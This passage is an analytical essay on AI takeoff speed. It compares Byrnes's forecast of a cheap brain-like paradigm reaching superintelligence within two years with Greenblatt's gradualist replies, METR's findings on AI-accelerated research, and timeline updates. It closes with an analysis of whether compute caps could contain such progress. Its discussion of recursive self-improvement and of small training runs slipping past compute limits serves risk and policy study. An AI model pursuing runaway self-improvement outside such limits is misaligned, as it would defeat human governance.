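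The final training run was probably one of the shortest steps. Training GPT-3 required about 3 × 10^23 operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 3 × 10^13 useful operations a second, would finish them in 12 days. Developers can shorten a run by using more chips, unless the model has to learn from slow events in the real world.

GPT-3 wrote fluently but often continued a question instead of answering it. To correct this, OpenAI had people write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained the model to give the kind of answers they preferred. People preferred the answers of a corrected model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion. Christiano and colleagues had published the underlying method in the same month as the transformer paper. Much of the delay therefore came from adapting a known idea to language and collecting the judgments. Testing also takes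 time, and OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished training in August 2022.

Once a product is ready, it can spread very quickly if people need only a web browser to use it. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. A company that has to reorganise its work around a new tool takes much longer to adopt it.

How soon rivals catch up depends on what they know and what they have already built. Google published the transformer, so OpenAI could build on it from the start. Google and Anthropic released public chatbots within four months of ChatGPT, since both had already trained large language models. A secret method that outsiders could not work out from the product would give its inventor a longer lead.

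The next invention could reach users faster. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that the path to GPT-4 included building huge data centres and training many specialists in machine learning and chips. Those data centres and specialists now exist, but they would help much less if a new method needed different chips, or if nobody knew how to correct its faults.

### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes published his forecast in June 2025. He starts from the premise that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, a learning algorithm in the cortex that nobody has yet found, and that large language models will never make up for its absence. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He offers three rough estimates for an AI built on the missing algorithm:

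- It could train from scratch to human level on about one consumer graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4.
- It would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. By Byrnes's reading, the *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.
- Between 0 and 2 years would pass from the time the method seemed irrelevant to general intelligence until it was superintelligent.

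Fifteen people could do the work at the high end of the last two ranges in two years. The forecast leaves out the work needed to make the method impressive at all, which Byrnes expects to be most of the total. He guessed that the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes argues for the short interval by comparing brain-like AI to AlphaZero. Unlike language models, which start by imitating human writing, AlphaZero started with random play and had to work up to the level of a skilled human. It then needed very little extra work to become far better than any human. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to follow the same course. An algorithm that could reach human understanding without copying it could improve further with more artificial neurons, higher speed and many copies that share what they learn.

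On these premises, most of the steps that delayed the transformer would take little time. Byrnes expects a full training run to last a couple of weeks, and he thinks researchers would use something like ten H100 data-centre chips rather than a single graphics card. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Ten H100s at full speed can do about 10^16 operations a second, so they would need a little over three weeks to do a thousandth of that, or 2 × 10^22 operations. His estimates roughly agree, although real training runs use chips at well below full speed.

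He also expects the developers to skip deployment. Training would be so cheap that they wouldn't need revenue to pay for it, and an engineer who could prepare the current model for customers could instead spend that time making it much better. So the public might not see a weaker product first. At the fast end of his range, a model would pass both thresholds in a single training run, perhaps in the same week.

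Byrnes still held these views in December 2026, when *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) again described the brain's learning algorithm as different from language models and more powerful. However, the progress of language models since 2025 has changed the starting point of the interval he forecasts, which runs from an impressive new method to superintelligence. He counts a new method as impressive only when it does something that language models can't. As the models improve, a new method has to be closer to superintelligence to qualify, so the interval shrinks even if the method develops no faster.

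### Would weaker versions come first?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most detailed reply, in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects somebody to build a weaker version of the new AI before anyone finds the most efficient one. Developers would combine the weaker version with language models, which would improve existing products and add to existing trends. It would need far more compute than the most efficient version. Greenblatt expects someone with a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, and he expects this to happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

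He doesn't think a simple core implies quick development. Someone could explain the core of a modern language model in 30 pages, yet researchers took many years to get from that core to today's systems. Developers could also add imitation to a brain-like algorithm to get useful results sooner, even though the brain uses less of it.

Greenblatt used AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much compute it takes to pass through the human range. He measured playing strength in standard deviations of human skill, assuming that there are between 100,000 and a million players. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the middle, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. By his estimate, each tenfold increase in compute added 2 to 4 standard deviations, so the climb would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expects a lower return, of about 1.2 standard deviations, when AI matches the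 best humans in general. If that rate held for the whole climb, it would take about

10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000

times as much compute. That would leave plenty of room for weaker versions, unless the new method started out so cheap that even this increase was affordable.

Progress in Go looks gradual or sudden depending on where the measurement starts. Greenblatt notes that Go programs took many years to move through the human range, and that programs using imitation and human rules of thumb got fairly close to the best players. AlphaGo then surpassed all human players within about two years. Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs and the missing algorithm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt answers that, if this comparison holds, language models will automate much human work first, and the new method will then overtake people over a year or two using vast amounts of compute. This change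 would still be very fast, but it would not come from a small group with a few chips.

Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps changes that help immediately, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements, each useful without the later ones. If there were 20 and researchers had found only a few, they might already have an AI with general abilities, but it would be very expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled worker. A third commenter pointed out that researchers could discover the improvements in a different order from evolution. Engineers developed the steam engine through cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern engine part by part may get nothing to work until the last part is in place.

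Byrnes accepts that weaker versions will exist but expects them to be unimpressive. In his view, an AI that lacked an essential part of the brain's algorithm could do nothing that language models can't. He also expects that adding imitation would hinder such an AI's learning.

In Christiano's version of the argument, if speed, scale and copying are easy ways to make AI more capable, developers are likely to use them before AI reaches human level, to make up for whatever it still does badly. AI would then be economically important well before it could do everything. In such scenarios, the world economy doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

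Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that is slow to remove. Even if developers use every easy improvement early, something would have to keep an AI that already does impressive things from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of anything that would. If researchers did get stuck, he expects them to find the missing details among some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

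Greenblatt suggests that inefficiency could slow progress after the invention. He expects the first AI of the new kind that matches top experts to need about a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and he thinks researchers would take a while to remove that disadvantage. Until then, progress would depend on how fast they could add chips. Language models provide some support for this, because their developers also made them useful before making them cheaper. Developers have also added new parts gradually, such as Kimi K3's recurrent layers. But language models learn from human text, so they are weak evidence about a method that has to discover everything for itself, and no such method exists to test.

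### Faster research without a new paradigm

Rapid change could also come from speeding up ordinary research. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of AI progress as the effort applied to improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Byrnes expects a new paradigm to make the difficulty small. If AI systems do much of the research, the effort can grow so fast that progress accelerates even if improvements remain hard to find.

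The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

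The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

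If the estimate is right, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from growth in training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to contribute three units, which means improving three times as fast.

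Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A simple model of this gives the rate of discovery as

√(labour × experimental compute)

To triple that rate with the same compute, researchers have to do nine times as much work in the same period. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 now that the easier discoveries have been made. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, progress could become much faster within a year. But as ideas get harder to find, researchers must keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace.

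In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's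 best human researchers without any AI.

| What the forecast extends | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent rise in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| The speed-up of research for each gain on Epoch AI's combined index | July or December 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
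| The group's full model, given a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

These forecasts agree more closely than is justified, since several rely on evidence from the same few months at one company. The last forecast gives an earlier date partly because the model includes further acceleration from automation. When the group also required the model to match a slower pace in May 2026, the date moved later.

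In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of both AI Futures Project updates, gave more than 50 percent. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. His estimate is compatible with his argument that weaker versions come first, because those versions are already in use and may be speeding up the work on stronger ones.

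Efficiency improvements that depend on scale make it harder to predict how far AI could progress without more chips. Forethought says that if past efficiency gains depended on growing compute, progress with a fixed supply should be slower than the historical trend. But today's much larger compute budgets may have made possible improvements that nobody has found yet, and AI researchers could find many of them quickly. The same evidence can therefore raise or lower the estimated chance of runaway progress on existing chips.

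### What limits on compute could achieve

A limit on training compute prevents a capability only while that capability needs more compute than the limit allows. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the largest runs today. Its proponents say the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms.

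Forethought argues that this threefold figure is too high for a world with a cap, because much of the past improvement appeared only as training runs grew. It calculates that the 21,400-fold gain in efficiency up to 2025 would have been only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, which lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 13. Most of that smaller gain came from one invention, the transformer.

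If efficiency tripled annually, a run at the cap would after five years match one that uses about 2.4 × 10^26 operations now, more than today's largest runs. With a 13-month doubling time, it would match one that uses about 2.5 × 10^25, close to GPT-4's total. The second rate comes from much smaller models, so we can't use it to calculate exactly how long a cap would last, but it suggests that a cap could work better than its proponents assume and would depend less on restricting research.

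The opposite policy would let training runs grow while trying to slow the discovery of better algorithms. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposal would allow runs to grow from 10^26 operations now to 10^32 in 2035. Forethought doubts that discovery could stay slow under those conditions. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM a hundredfold at current scale, and researchers would be unlikely to overlook it. Delay could also make the eventual jump larger, since an improvement whose benefit grows with scale would arrive when training runs were bigger.

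A cap on large training runs would not cover Byrnes's invention, because a run of 2 × 10^22 operations is 50 times smaller than the proposed limit. He expects that tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could afford such a run once they knew the method, and he thinks that knowing what the giant data centres are running would help only slightly. Governments would have to control clusters as small as ten chips, or stop researchers from publishing experiments on tiny models, which he considers too unlikely to be worth discussing.

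If Greenblatt is right about the order of events, a cap would still matter. One commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* put a human lifetime of learning at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost about $200,000 to run in 2025. A first version that needed a thousand times as much would use 3 × 10^26, or 300 times the cap. Researchers would have to make the method 300 times more efficient before anyone could legally train it to that level. That would take about five years if efficiency tripled annually and about nine at the slower rate. It could take less time if researchers could learn how from small experiments.
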